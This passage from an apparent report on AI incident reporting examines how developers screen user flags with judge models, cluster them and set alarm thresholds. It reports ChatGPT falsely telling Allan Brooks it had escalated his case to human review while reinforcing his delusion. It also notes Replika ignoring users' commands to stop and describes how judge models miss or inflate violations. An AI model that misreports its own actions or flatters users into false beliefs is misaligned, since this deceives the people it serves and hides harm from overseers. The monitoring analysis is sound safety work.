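*PROBE* (Mishra, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports a far worse result with rules that look easier. The study tested a flight-booking assistant on 20 policies. Ordinary code could check 16 of them, and a judge model handled the other four. Two of the researchers labelled 208 cases under those four policies and almost always agreed with each other (kappa 0.985), but the judge matched them on only 39.6%. One policy required the assistant to get explicit confirmation before changing a booking, and every violation of it that the judge reported in this sample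 was a false alarm.

Mishra and colleagues also trained other models to provoke violations, using the judge's verdicts as part of the reward. As one of these models trained, the number of confirmation policy breaches the judge reported rose from 133 to 302, and code confirmed none of them. A screen can therefore report more violations solely because its judge makes more errors. Developers should check rules with code where possible.

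Long records are particularly hard for automated judges to assess. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), the judges agreed well with people on whether a coding agent had read forbidden files or exhausted its resources, but they struggled to decide whether it had followed its instructions, which required tracing every action through a long log. Flags about a whole conversation pose a similar problem.

Newer models don't necessarily solve this. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) used a committee of Fable 5, GPT 5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. On one benchmark, the committee agreed with people on 24 of 30 runs but found only one of the five violations that people had found. A committee that never reported a violation would have agreed on 25 runs. Thirty runs are too few to estimate recall precisely, but they show that a screen can agree with people on most runs and still miss most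 violations.

Agreement ranges from 40% to 87%, so a developer can't rely on an accuracy figure from someone else's study. It has to measure its judge on its own rules, one rule at a time, and report recall separately from agreement. The 90% recall in the worked example may be too high.

### Whether a model overlooks its own mistakes

A developer will probably use its own model as the judge, because this is cheap and keeps users' conversations in-house. But the judge may have the same blind spots as the model that wrote the response, which is also a risk when an assistant helps users report.

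Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested this using tasks whose answers code could check. They looked only at criteria that a response had objectively failed and measured how often the judge marked those criteria as met. They divided the judge's error rate for its own responses by its error rate for responses from unrelated models. A ratio of 1 would mean no favouritism.

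On a coding benchmark, the ratio was 1.78 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and about 20 for GPT-5, even though GPT-5 was the most accurate judge, with 97% of its verdicts correct. GPT-5 writes better code, so its mistakes may simply be harder to spot. Pombal and colleagues checked this by comparing responses of similar difficulty. GPT-5's ratio fell but stayed above 7 in three of the four difficulty groups, and the effect disappeared in the easiest group.

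The bias wasn't universal. Two of the 12 judges had ratios below 1 on the coding benchmark, and on a test of simple instructions, such as avoiding commas, only a few had ratios clearly above 1. SpecEval is also somewhat reassuring, because each developer's own judge gave scores close to the average from three developers' judges. But an average over all responses can hide a bias that matters mainly when a response is wrong, which is the kind of response a screen is meant to find.

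Even a moderate bias would affect the worked example. If the screen missed 10% of violations by unrelated models but 15% of those by its own model, it would drop 300 real violations instead of 200.

The obvious remedies help only a little. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that every judge ranked its own medical answers more favourably than outside judges did, and that hiding which model had written an answer removed only about 8% of the bias. Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote among judges from five model families reduced the bias but did not eliminate it. They also found more self-preference on criteria about communication and emergency referrals than on criteria about accuracy, which is a problem for screening flags from people in distress.

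These tests would miss an error that every model shares. If all the judges have learned the same wrong dose from similar training data, each will be as lenient with other models as with itself, and the ratio will be 1. In that case, the user's comment may help more than another judge. In Pombal and colleagues' tests, the judge saw the conversation and the criterion but no complaint from a user. A judge that reads "The bottle says 240 mg" has a fact that the original model lacked, though it might also accept complaints that are wrong.

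### The Allan Brooks case

In May 2025 Allan Brooks, who ran a recruiting business in Ontario, asked ChatGPT to explain pi. Over the next three weeks they exchanged more than a million words, and ChatGPT persuaded Brooks that he had discovered a revolutionary theory of numbers that could break the encryption protecting payments and private messages. According to the Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint* (2025), filed in Brooks's lawsuit against OpenAI, he asked for a reality check more than 50 times and ChatGPT reassured him each time. He wrote to the US National Security Agency and the Canadian police. He stopped believing in the theory after describing it to Google's Gemini, which put the chance that it was true close to zero.

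Brooks then tried to report the conversation from within the chat. Adler (2025), in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, analysed the transcripts with Brooks's permission. ChatGPT told Brooks it would "escalate this conversation internally right now for review by OpenAI". When he questioned this, it claimed that his distress had automatically triggered an alert and that it had triggered another manually. When he asked for an update a few hours later, it described the conversation as a "high-severity incident" awaiting human review.

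None of this was true. OpenAI confirmed to Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, that ChatGPT can't start a human review or see whether automated monitoring has raised an alert. A less sceptical user would have believed that OpenAI had the report and stopped there.

Brooks emailed OpenAI's support team instead. He wrote that he wanted to "formally report a deeply troubling experience", described its severe psychological effect on him and offered the full transcripts. After some automated messages, he received a personal reply that explained how to change both the name ChatGPT used for him and what it remembered about him. Brooks answered that he was reporting psychological harm and asked for his report to go to the Trust & Safety or legal team. The second reply gave general information about hallucinations (false statements by a model) and suggested using the thumbs-down. He wrote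 a third time and attached files of excerpts, but OpenAI still didn't engage with the details.

The complaint quotes a later reply in which a support agent acknowledged "a critical failure in the safeguards", but it doesn't show whether anyone who could change the model saw the report. When Nolan (2025, *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation shows how quickly*) asked about Adler's findings, OpenAI said that the conversations involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that it had since improved how ChatGPT responds to people in distress.

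The replies look as if a system picked the closest match from a fixed list of topics. Brooks had described how ChatGPT behaved towards him, which resembles a question about personalisation, and its false statements, which resemble a question about hallucinations. Neither topic covered a model that had encouraged a delusion for three weeks. This is an inference from the replies, since OpenAI hasn't explained how it chose them.

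OpenAI had already identified sycophancy as something ChatGPT should avoid, and it had tools that could detect it. Adler ran OpenAI's classifiers on one conversation in which ChatGPT had sent Brooks more than 200 messages. They marked 83% of those messages as over-validating him and 86% as showing unwavering agreement. Adler told Nolan that this signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop". The percentages alone don't show that the classifiers would have worked as an alarm, because that depends on how often they also mark harmless conversations. But Brooks had already reported the conversation, so running the classifiers on it would have taken almost no resources.

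A judge model might have helped too. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) compared three judge models with a human consensus on responses to users showing signs of psychosis. The seven criteria included whether a response validated a delusion. Agreement with the consensus, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.56 to 0.75 across the judges and from 0.34 to 1.00 on individual criteria. This level of agreement is good enough to bring many such conversations to a person's attention, once someone has written the criteria.

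### The emails to OpenAI's executives

Some early signs of the same problem had reached OpenAI two months before Brooks's conversation. In March 2025, Sam Altman, the chief executive, and other leaders received a wave of puzzling emails, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), which drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. The senders described incredible conversations with ChatGPT. They felt that it understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Altman forwarded the emails to a few colleagues and asked them to look into the matter. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, recalled that this put the new behaviour "on our radar".

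These emails got attention, but OpenAI couldn't tell how common such conversations were. Its investigations team was looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. In the same month, OpenAI and MIT researchers published findings that the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that months passed before OpenAI acted on the researchers' idea of prompting people to take breaks in very long sessions.

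An automated screen would probably have handled the emails worse than Altman did. The senders were delighted with ChatGPT and weren't alleging a violation. Software that looks for complaints would have filed the messages as praise, whereas a person could see that they were strange.

A screen can drop most reports of violations that fit no existing category and still have high overall recall. Suppose that, of the 2,000 real violations in the worked example, 1,900 fit an existing category and 100 don't. If the screen keeps 94% of the first group and 14% of the second, it keeps 1,786 plus 14, the same 1,800 as before. Its recall is still 90%, but it has dropped 86 of the 100 violations that the developer knows least about.

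The simplest remedy is to add a "none of these" category and send every flag in it straight to a person. If 3% of the 100,000 flags fell into it, reading them would take 250 hours, or a week's work for about six reviewers. At $5 a review, this would cost $15,000, or about $174 for each of the 86 violations recovered. It only works if the software can leave a flag unclassified when nothing fits, and if the reviewers have time to read a message like Brooks's to the end.

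## Counting repeated flags and setting thresholds

A developer can count repeated flags only after deciding which ones are about the same behaviour. Suppose one parent flags an adult dose of paracetamol for a four-year-old, another flags an ibuprofen dose for a toddler, and a third writes in Portuguese that a cough syrup isn't safe for babies. These could be three separate problems, one problem with children's medicines, or part of a larger problem in which the model fails to use details that users gave several messages earlier. How the developer groups the flags can determine whether the count reaches a threshold.

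### Grouping flags by meaning

People describe the same fault in different words, so software has to group flags by meaning, usually with embeddings, as Clio does. *LLM-Guided Lifecycle-Aware Clustering of Multi-Turn Customer Support Conversations* (Pattnayak, Chowdhuri and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Oracle, a cloud computing company, applied to about 90,000 support chats. A language model splits each chat into themes and extracts each complaint. Software then deletes near-identical complaints within a chat, so a customer who mentions a failed login three times counts once. It keeps identical complaints from different chats, because those show that a problem recurs. The language model assigns each complaint to one of seven service areas, and a clustering algorithm groups the complaints within each area.

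When a new complaint arrives, the software finds the five clusters with the closest embeddings, and the language model picks one of them or none. Unmatched complaints go into a pool. After each batch, the model checks whether at least ten similar complaints in the pool could form a new cluster. The system also merges clusters that overlap heavily and splits clusters whose members have drifted unusually far apart.

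The minimum group size of ten makes sense for cloud support because it keeps out trivial groups, but a developer that used it for flags would leave the first nine reports of a new kind of harm ungrouped. In their evaluation, Pattnayak and colleagues more than doubled a standard score for how compact and well separated the clusters were, but a compact cluster can still mix two faults that users describe in similar words.

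That risk is greater for flags than for automated error reports. *Debugging in the (Very) Large* describes Windows Error Reporting, which Microsoft uses to collect crash reports from about a billion computers. It reports that programmers were 4.5 to 5.1 times more likely to fix a bug reported by the system than one reported directly by a person. The paper attributes this difference to automated reports recording a program's internal state, while people describe external symptoms. Similarly, a parent who flags a response can report that the dose was wrong, but not that the model lost track of the child's age.

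### Clusters that are too narrow or too broad

Microsoft's *Microspeak* (2020) explains the names the company's engineers use for both grouping errors. "Bucket spray" occurs when software sorts reports of one fault into many tiny groups, for instance because their timestamps differ. A fault that occurs tens of thousands of times a day can then produce tens of thousands of groups with one report each, and none of them triggers an investigation. A "bucket bug" is a single group full of unrelated failures.

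Clusters that are too narrow or too broad can hide the same problem. Suppose a model update causes 40 flags a week about children's doses, and the developer investigates any cluster that receives 10. If the software makes a separate cluster for each of 12 medicines, each gets three or four flags and the developer investigates none of them. If it puts everything into a "medical errors" cluster that normally receives 400 flags a week, the total rises to 440. A threshold of 450 would give a false alarm in about 0.8% of normal weeks, but it would catch this rise in only about a third of weeks. In a cluster for children's doses that normally receives four flags a week, an extra 40 would be obvious.

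Software that chooses its own number of clusters can easily make them too broad. *What Users Value and Critique* (2025) grouped the complaints in reviews of AI-powered mobile apps and settled on 15 clusters, because adding more did not improve the separation between them. Fifteen themes may be enough for a product manager, but they are far too few to isolate a problem such as wrong doses for children. Similarly, the drug-safety paper *How to interact with medical terminologies?* reports that grouping related side-effect terms increased the number of warnings but did not necessarily produce them earlier, and suggests that the groups were too large.

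Microsoft's engineers did not worry much about merging two bugs by mistake, because once they had fixed the first, reports of the second would keep coming and dominate the group. This works when software reports crashes automatically and in huge numbers. With flags, staff might close the cluster after fixing the larger fault, and the remaining fault might produce too few flags to reopen it.

A sensible compromise is to count each flag at several levels, such as paracetamol doses for under-fives, all children's doses and all medical errors. The developer then has more clusters to watch, so more of them are likely to cross a threshold by chance.

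Changing the clustering software can also produce a false trend. Microsoft calls this "failure shift." Reports move from an old group to a new one, so the old bug seems fixed while a new one seems to be growing. Engineers then waste time looking for the update that caused the new bug. A developer can avoid this by running the previous months' flags through the new software before comparing counts.

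### A fixed threshold

Suppose that a cluster normally receives four flags a week and the developer investigates when it receives ten or more. These figures are hypothetical. If flags arrive independently at a steady average rate, the weekly count follows a Poisson distribution, in which the probability of exactly *k* flags when the average is *λ* is:

*e*^(−*λ*) × *λ*^*k* / *k*!

Adding up the probabilities for ten flags and above gives the chance of an alarm.

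| What happens | Expected flags a week | Chance of 10 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 4 | 0.8% |
| The model makes the error twice as often | 8 | 28% |
| Traffic doubles and the model behaves as before | 8 | 28% |
| The model makes the error three times as often | 12 | 76% |

The threshold gives a false alarm about once in 123 weeks. But it misses a doubling of the error in 72% of weeks, so the developer would take three and a half weeks on average to notice. Lowering the threshold to eight would catch the doubling in 55% of weeks, but it would also give a false alarm in 5% of normal weeks.

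Organisations with long experience of complaints avoid relying on a single number. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) says "there is no set number" of complaints needed to open an investigation. According to NHTSA's *Resources Related to Investigations and Recalls*, staff review every complaint and consider both the frequency and the potential severity of a defect. Raymond Chen likewise says in *Microspeak* that no magic number of crashes makes Windows Error Reporting file a bug. The decision depends on the nature of the failure, how its rate compares with those of other failures and whether that rate has changed.

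### Dividing flags by exposure

The developer can't tell from the table whether the model got worse or traffic rose. To distinguish the two, it has to divide flags by exposure, the number of conversations in which the behaviour could have occurred. If the four flags came from two million conversations, the normal rate is two per million. When traffic doubles to four million conversations, the developer should expect eight flags, and a threshold of 16 would keep false alarms at 0.8% of weeks. With the extra traffic, a doubling of the error rate would raise the expected count to 16, and the developer would catch it in 53% of weeks, up from 28% at the original traffic.

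NHTSA makes a similar adjustment when it measures complaints against the number of vehicles manufactured and their years in service. The right denominator is harder to find for an AI model. Flags about children's doses need to be divided by the number of conversations about children's medicines, because a flu outbreak could double those conversations while total traffic stays the same. Counting these conversations requires a classifier, and replacing it could suddenly change the apparent flag rate.

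Data on self-driving cars show how much the denominator matters. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares incident counts with California's records of the miles that companies drove autonomously. Between December 2020 and November 2024, the number of self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database, a public collection drawn mostly from news reports, stayed roughly flat, while incidents per million miles declined. The decline was small enough to be chance (p = 0.27), so neither figure establishes whether the cars became safer.

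### Watching 500 clusters at once

If a developer applies a threshold with a 0.8% weekly false alarm rate to 500 clusters, and each averages four flags a week, about four clusters will produce a false alarm every week, or more than 200 a year. If traffic doubled and the developer did not adjust for exposure, about 142 clusters would pass the threshold in a single week.

The standard remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable chance of a false alarm by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false alarm among 500 clusters below 5% a week, each cluster can have a chance of at most 0.01%. This raises the threshold from 10 flags to 14. The developer would then catch a doubling of the flag rate in only 3.4% of weeks, an average wait of about 29 weeks. A tripling would still set off an alarm in 32% of weeks.

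Checking the same cluster every week creates the same problem over time. An unchanged cluster with a 0.8% chance of a false alarm each week has about a 35% chance of at least one in a year. Pooling four weeks of flags makes a doubling easier to detect, but the developer may have to wait a month for the result. A better method would add up the evidence continuously without increasing the risk of a false alarm at each look.

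### Comparing a group's share of reports with its base share

Microsoft's engineers once received many crash reports that seemed to come from Windows itself. They noticed that 96% of the affected computers had the same third-party driver (software that operates a device), although its market share was much lower. The vendor then found a bug in the driver. The driver's unexpectedly large share of the crashes mattered more than the number of crashes.

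*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) turns this kind of comparison into a test that an organisation can repeat after every report. The test is meant to find groups of people who suffer a harm more often than average when the only evidence is who reports it. The organisation chooses a threshold *β*, and the test looks for groups whose share of the people who report is more than *β* times their base share, which is their share of everyone who could report.

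A group could be over-represented because it suffers more harm or because its members report more readily. To separate these explanations, Dai and colleagues define the report-to-incidence ratio, which is the probability of a report divided by the probability of harm. Unfounded reports count towards it too. In the formulas below, R means that a person reports, Y that they suffered the harm, and G that they belong to the group. The test needs one assumption, that the group's ratio is at most *b* times the ratio for the whole population:

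Pr(R | G) / Pr(Y | G) ≤ *b* × Pr(R) / Pr(Y)

Rearranging this gives:

Pr(Y | G) / Pr(Y) ≥ (1 / *b*) × Pr(R | G) / Pr(R)

The left side is the group's relative risk, meaning its rate of harm divided by the average rate. By Bayes' rule, the last fraction on the right equals Pr(G | R) / Pr(G), which is the group's share among reports divided by its base share. If the test has established that this is at least *β*, then:

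relative risk ≥ *β* / *b*

Dai and colleagues give an example in which no group's report-to-incidence ratio is more than 25% above average, so *b* = 1.25. If a group's share of reports is at least 1.75 times its base share, its relative risk is at least 1.75 / 1.25 = 1.4, meaning its members suffer the harm at least 40% more often than average.

The study did not test the following chatbot example, which is hypothetical. Suppose 8% of conversations about medicines are in Portuguese, but 14% of the flags about wrong doses come from them. Portuguese conversations then produce 1.75 times as many of these flags per conversation as average. If Portuguese speakers send at most 25% more flags per wrong dose than average, the model gets doses wrong at least 1.4 times as often in Portuguese as it does overall. If they might send 75% more, the lower limit falls to 1, and the difference in flags could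 come entirely from how often users flag errors.

The organisation can't check the assumed value of *b* from reports alone. The test can also miss a real problem. A language with twice the average rate of wrong doses but half the average report-to-incidence ratio would have exactly its base share of flags, so the test would not pick it out.

Groups don't have to be demographic. Dai and colleagues mention batches of a medicine, and a developer could treat model versions the same way. For example, a new version might handle 20% of conversations but receive 45% of the flags about flattery. The choice of groups matters because the test only detects differences between them. If an update made a model equally sycophantic in every language, no language's share of flags would change, but the new version's share would. The developer still needs to track flags per conversation, because the test would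 miss harm that affects every group equally.

### Two ways to run the test

Dai and colleagues propose two algorithms that keep a running score for each group, update it after every report and raise an alarm when it crosses a threshold. The threshold keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm for any group below a chosen level, *α*, however long the test runs.

The first algorithm, a sequential Z-test, simply counts the reports from each group. After *t* reports, the threshold is:

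*t* × *β* × base share + *C* × √(2.07 × *t* × ln(*m* × (2 + log₂ *t*)² / *α*))

The first part is the number of reports that would come from the group if its share were exactly *β* times its base share. The second part is a safety margin that allows for chance, repeated checks and the number of groups, *m*. Setting *C* to one half makes the guarantee hold for any number of reports. A smaller value, which depends on the group's size, triggers alarms sooner, but the guarantee is then only approximate and the organisation has to set a minimum number of reports before the test can stop.

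In the Portuguese illustration, *β* times the base share is 14%. With 50 languages, *α* at 10% and *C* at one half, the threshold would be 216 Portuguese flags out of the first 1,000, or 21.6%. After 10,000 flags it would be 1,646, or 16.5%, because the safety margin shrinks as evidence accumulates.

The second algorithm works like a gambler who bets against the claim that the group is not over-represented. The gambler starts with one unit of money and stakes some of it on the next report coming from the group. If the stake is half and *β* times the base share is 14%, a report from the group multiplies the money by 1.43 and any other report multiplies it by 0.93. The gambler breaks even on average if the group's true share is 14%, and loses on average if it is lower. In either case, by Ville's inequality, the chance of ever multiplying the starting money by *K* is at most 1 in *K*. The algorithm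 adjusts the stake as reports come in and raises an alarm when the money reaches *m* / *α*.

With the Bonferroni correction, going from one group to 29 raises the target from 10 units to 290. Because winnings multiply, only about ten extra wins in a row, each multiplying the total by 1.43, would cover the difference. Both algorithms carry evidence forward, whereas the weekly count restarts from zero every Monday.

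### How many reports the test needs

Dai and colleagues first applied the algorithms to real reports of myocarditis after Covid-19 vaccination in the US database VAERS. They divided people into 29 groups by age and sex and set *β* to 2, assuming that no group sends false reports at more than twice the average rate of all reports. The betting algorithm would have picked out men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on 23 March 2021, and males aged 12 to 17 after 241 reports, on 8 May, around the time regulators extended the vaccine to 12- to 15-year-olds.

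The mortgage data were a harder case. Dai and colleagues took about 183,000 applicants whom three large US lenders had turned down in 2019 and divided them into 115 groups by sex, race and age. They defined harm as being refused a loan despite a healthy debt-to-income ratio. No reporting system existed, so they simulated one. In some runs, they assumed that every rejected applicant reported. The table gives the number of reports before an alarm, averaged over 100 random orderings for the mortgage data.

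| Algorithm | Vaccine: men 18–29, *β* = 2 | Vaccine: males 12–17, *β* = 2 | Mortgages: first group, *β* = 1.2 | Mortgages: first group, *β* = 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Betting | 61 | 241 | 519 | 9,977 |
| Z-test, approximate guarantee | 34 | 256 | 69 | 2,703 |
| Z-test, full guarantee | 69 | 530 | 1,546 | 29,751 (24 of 100 runs raised no alarm within 40,000 reports) |

The betting algorithm looks like the best choice. In these mortgage runs, the first group it found had an average relative risk of 1.65 at the lower *β* and 1.89 at the higher one. The Z-test was faster but less reliable. When Dai and colleagues simulated applicants with worse finances reporting more often and set *β* to 1.6, the Z-test stopped after an average of 271 reports, but the groups it found had an average relative risk of only 1.05.

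The vaccine result is impressive, though Dai and colleagues already knew to look for myocarditis. They also had to estimate some base shares by multiplying the vaccination rate for an age group by the rate for a sex. A chatbot's developer could often get base shares from its own logs.

The number of reports needed is a bigger obstacle. At the 12 flags a week estimated earlier for a rare failure, 61 reports would take five weeks, 519 would take 43 weeks and 9,977 about 16 years. The larger of two equally harmed groups also triggers an alarm sooner, so speakers of a minority language would wait longest. Dai and colleagues recommend starting with a low *β*, since the organisation can validly rerun the test with a higher one.

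### Repeat flaggers, campaigns and news coverage

The Poisson model and these versions of the sequential test assume that flags arrive independently, which they often don't. During a malware outbreak in 2007, one computer sent 27,000 error reports to Windows Error Reporting. Much milder repetition can make a threshold unreliable. Suppose a cluster still averages four flags a week, but each user who flags it sends four, so it averages one such user a week. Three of these users in a week are enough to pass the threshold of ten, and the chance of a false alarm rises from 0.8% to 8%.

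The obvious fix is to count each user once per cluster but keep the repeat flags, since they may show that one person is suffering the same harm repeatedly. Because Anthropic separates feedback from user IDs, it can't distinguish ten users from one user who flagged ten times unless it keeps a scrambled code for each account.

Organised campaigns are harder to handle. Dai and colleagues acknowledge in their framework for aggregated reporting that people may try to game such a system, and cite review bombing, in which a crowd floods a product with bad reviews. Thirty people in a group chat could raise a cluster from four flags to 34 in an afternoon. New accounts, identical prompts and a burst of flags within hours would all suggest a campaign.

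Discarding flags from a suspected campaign would be a mistake, because campaigners can be right. Thirty flags from a campaign deserve about as much attention as one good flag. The complaints that led OpenAI to withdraw its sycophantic GPT-4o update spread partly because users saw and shared each other's posts. Some of those users had deliberately provoked unsafe responses, so their examples could be real violations but weak evidence of how often ordinary users would receive such responses. A developer could leave a suspected campaign out of its estimate of that rate and still have someone read several of the conversations.

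News coverage changes how readily people flag responses. If a television report about chatbots and medicines led three times as many affected users to flag wrong doses, the expected weekly count for a cluster would rise from four flags to 12. The threshold of ten would then trigger an alarm in 76% of weeks, even though the model was no worse. Dividing by the number of conversations wouldn't correct for this, because that number wouldn't have changed.

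Abraham and colleagues try to correct for attention by including Google search interest in their model. Raw counts of deepfake incidents surged in 2023, but after they adjusted for searches and the availability of deepfake tools, the main shift appeared in March 2022. People may search for a harm because it has become more common, so adjusting for searches can remove part of the real increase. They also compared monthly self-driving car incidents in the media-based database with the collisions that companies had to report to California, and found a correlation of only 0.12 from 2019 to early 2025. A spike in flags after a news story is a reason to check a sample of conversations, but it doesn't measure how much the model has changed.

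### Giving some users more weight

A developer could reduce the effect of careless flags and campaigns by giving more weight to users whose earlier flags proved correct. As a hypothetical scheme, it could set each user's weight to:

(confirmed flags + 1) / (reviewed flags + 50)

A newcomer gets a weight of 0.02, which matches the 2% of flags that were about real violations in the screening example. A user with five confirmed flags out of ten gets 0.10, so two flags from this user count as much as ten from newcomers. Someone with no confirmed flags out of 50 gets 0.01. The added 1 and 50 stop a single lucky or unlucky flag from changing the weight too much.

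This would probably make the average flag more informative, but it would also silence people the developer most needs to hear from. Most people who experience a rare, serious failure will probably be newcomers to flagging, like a parent who flags a response for the first time when the model recommends a dangerous dose. If a new product brings in a million users with no record, the developer will be slowest to respond when it knows least about how they use the model.

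Minorities face a further problem because the weight measures agreement with reviewers, not accuracy. Suppose an English speaker and a Yoruba speaker have each had 40 flags reviewed, and 20 of each person's flags were about real violations. Reviewers confirm 18 of the English speaker's flags, but they rely on a poor translation of the Yoruba conversations and confirm only nine of those. The weights are 0.21 and 0.11, so the Yoruba speaker's flags count for about half as much despite being equally accurate. With a lower weight, fewer of this user's flags reach a reviewer, which leaves fewer chances to improve the record. The same would happen to someone who keeps reporting a kind of harm that the rules don't yet recognise.

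Anthropic's policy of eventually ignoring people who send many unfounded notices amounts to giving them a weight of zero. It seems better for the developer to use weights to decide which flags to read first, but never let a weight fall below a newcomer's, and count every user equally towards the threshold. This gives up some protection against campaigns, but a campaign takes up some hours of reviewers' time, whereas a biased weight can hide a group's complaints indefinitely.

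### Acting on a single flag

A developer who sets any threshold above one flag is choosing to wait while more users experience the harm. If users flag 1% of wrong doses for children, the tenth flag will arrive after about 1,000 wrong doses on average. By the earlier cost calculation, a flag about a child's dose is worth reading if it has more than a 0.01% chance of being right, so there is no reason to wait for nine more.

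The European Medicines Agency (EMA) keeps a list of conditions that are inherently serious and often caused by medicines. According to EMA's *Signal management*, regulators use the list to focus on reports that deserve special attention "irrespective of statistical criteria". Under the US Food and Drug Administration's *Guidance for Industry*, even one well-documented case can count as a signal, especially if the condition is extremely rare without the drug or the symptoms return when the patient takes the drug again.

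An AI developer could keep a similar list, which might include wrong doses for children, encouragement of suicide, sexual content involving minors and support for a delusion. A person would review any plausible flag in these categories, however few flags were in its cluster. Allan Brooks's report of a three-week delusion would have been reviewed even without similar flags. If 500 of OpenAI's estimated 120,000 weekly flags fell into these categories, reading them at five minutes each would take 42 hours, roughly one reviewer's week.

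The main objection is that vivid individual cases can distract staff from common faults that do more harm in total. Microsoft built its crash reporting partly so that programmers would fix the bugs affecting the most users, not only those affecting the "loudest customers". That is a good reason to rank ordinary faults by count, but not to ignore a credible report that a model encouraged someone to kill themselves. The list needs to stay short, however. The EMA leaves out conditions that are common in the general population, and a developer that listed every "harmful" response would end up reading most of its flags. Users may also learn that ticking a severe category gets attention, so the decision should depend on the conversation as well as the category ticked.

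A single flag justifies an investigation, though usually not an immediate change to the model. The reviewer should first read the conversation and then have software run the same prompts again, which is the closest equivalent to giving a patient the drug a second time. If the model gives the wrong dose again, the developer has strong evidence from one report. The developer learns much less if the error doesn't recur, because a model that gives the wrong dose once in 1,000 attempts has about a 90% chance of passing 100 reruns.

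## Violations that never reach a reviewer

Investigating single flags helps only if a user sends one and the screen passes it on. Most violations probably never get that far.

### From 1,000 violations to six flags

Suppose a model starts telling people with kidney disease that ibuprofen is safe for them, and does so 1,000 times a week. The developer's categories cover wrong doses but not medicines that are dangerous for people with a particular illness. The rates in this table are invented.

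| Stage | Share that gets through | Number left |
|---|---|---|
| The model gives the bad advice | | 1,000 |
| The user notices | 30% | 300 |
| The user flags it | 5% | 15 |
| The screen passes the flag to a person | 40% | 6 |

The developer never hears from the 700 users who notice nothing wrong, whether or not they take the ibuprofen. Another 285 notice the problem but close the app without flagging the response. The screen then drops nine of the 15 flags because the judge model checks the dose and rates it correct.

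The fourth loss happens when too few flags remain to reach the threshold for an investigation. The cluster averages six flags a week. If the weekly count follows a Poisson distribution, it would reach a threshold of ten in only about 8% of weeks. The developer would take 12 weeks on average to notice, and by then about 12,000 people would have received the advice. With a threshold of three, the count would be high enough in about 94% of weeks.

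A lower threshold also produces more investigations that find nothing. Suppose that the developer watches 500 other clusters, that each receives an average of two unfounded flags per week after screening, and that an investigation takes two hours, including reruns of the prompts.

| Threshold | Chance of catching the ibuprofen error in a week | Needless investigations | Hours they take |
|---|---|---|---|
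| 10 | 8% | One in 43 weeks | Almost none |
| 5 | 71% | 26 a week | 53 a week |
| 3 | 94% | 162 a week | 323 a week |

Lowering the threshold from ten to five seems well worth the extra 53 hours of work a week, because it cuts the average wait from 12 weeks to about 10 days, which would spare roughly 10,000 people. Lowering it from five to three takes another 270 hours every week and would spare only about 330 more people each time such an error appears. That could still be worthwhile for errors that kill people, but not for errors of tone.

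The developer could also try to raise the rates at the earlier stages. Because the rates multiply, doubling any one of them would raise the average from six flags to 12, and the cluster would reach ten flags in 76% of weeks. The 5% rate has the most room to grow. A simpler form might double it, but would not bring in flags from the 700 people who noticed nothing.

### How much goes unreported in medicine

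In this example, the reporting rate, or the share of violations that a user flags, is 1.5%. No AI developer appears to have published a real reporting rate. Drug safety researchers can estimate a similar rate by comparing the reactions that doctors reported with those found by closely monitoring patients.

*Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that estimated what share of reactions went unreported. The median estimate was 94%, and the middle half of the estimates ran from 82% to 98%. Serious reactions often went unreported too. In the general-practice studies that looked at this, the median was 80% for serious reactions and 95% for all reactions. In comparable hospital studies, the median for serious reactions was 95%.

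If AI users reported 6% of violations, as in the median drug study, the 1,000 bad answers would produce 60 flags. About 24 would pass the screen, and the cluster would reach ten nearly every week. But most of those drug reports came from health professionals, who can recognise side effects. A user asking about ibuprofen usually knows less about the drug and may not recognise a bad answer. Tapping a button does take less effort than filling in a medical form, though. The true rate for AI could be well above or below 1.5%, and it surely varies with the kind of violation.

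A developer could measure its own reporting rate in much the same way. Reviewers would find, say, 400 violations by reading conversations chosen without regard to flags, then check how many of them users had flagged. If users had flagged six, the reporting rate would be 1.5%, with a margin of error from about 0.6% to 3.2%. The main difficulty is finding that many violations when they are of a rare kind.

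### What users complain about

Public complaints give some idea of what people notice and mind enough to write about. Li, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Trustworthy AI*, collected Reddit discussions of seven chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, from November 2022 to June 2025. They filtered 28,058 posts and 348,231 comments down to 4,438 posts and 48,797 comments. A language model extracted the risks users described and sorted them into seven categories from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. It chose the right category for 87% of the 200 entries that the researchers had coded by hand.

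Users complained most about reliability problems, which include false statements and poor performance. They associated GPT more with safety and fairness problems, Gemini with privacy problems and Claude with security problems. These differences may reflect who discusses each chatbot as much as the chatbots themselves. The researchers also collected top-ranking posts, so a complaint was more likely to enter the sample if other Reddit users found it interesting.

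Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi (2025), in *AI-induced Sexual Harassment*, searched reviews of Replika, a companion chatbot, for complaints that it had sexually harassed users. They started with 154,315 English-language reviews from Google's app store, removed very short and long ones, and kept the 35,105 with negative sentiment. GPT-3.5 Turbo picked out 1,040 that seemed to make this complaint. Human annotators rejected 240 of these, leaving 800.

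In 177 of the 800 reviews, users described unwanted behaviour that persisted, often after they had objected. In 85, the chatbot had ignored safeguards such as the user's chosen relationship setting or a command to stop. Like Allan Brooks, many of these users had first complained to the chatbot.

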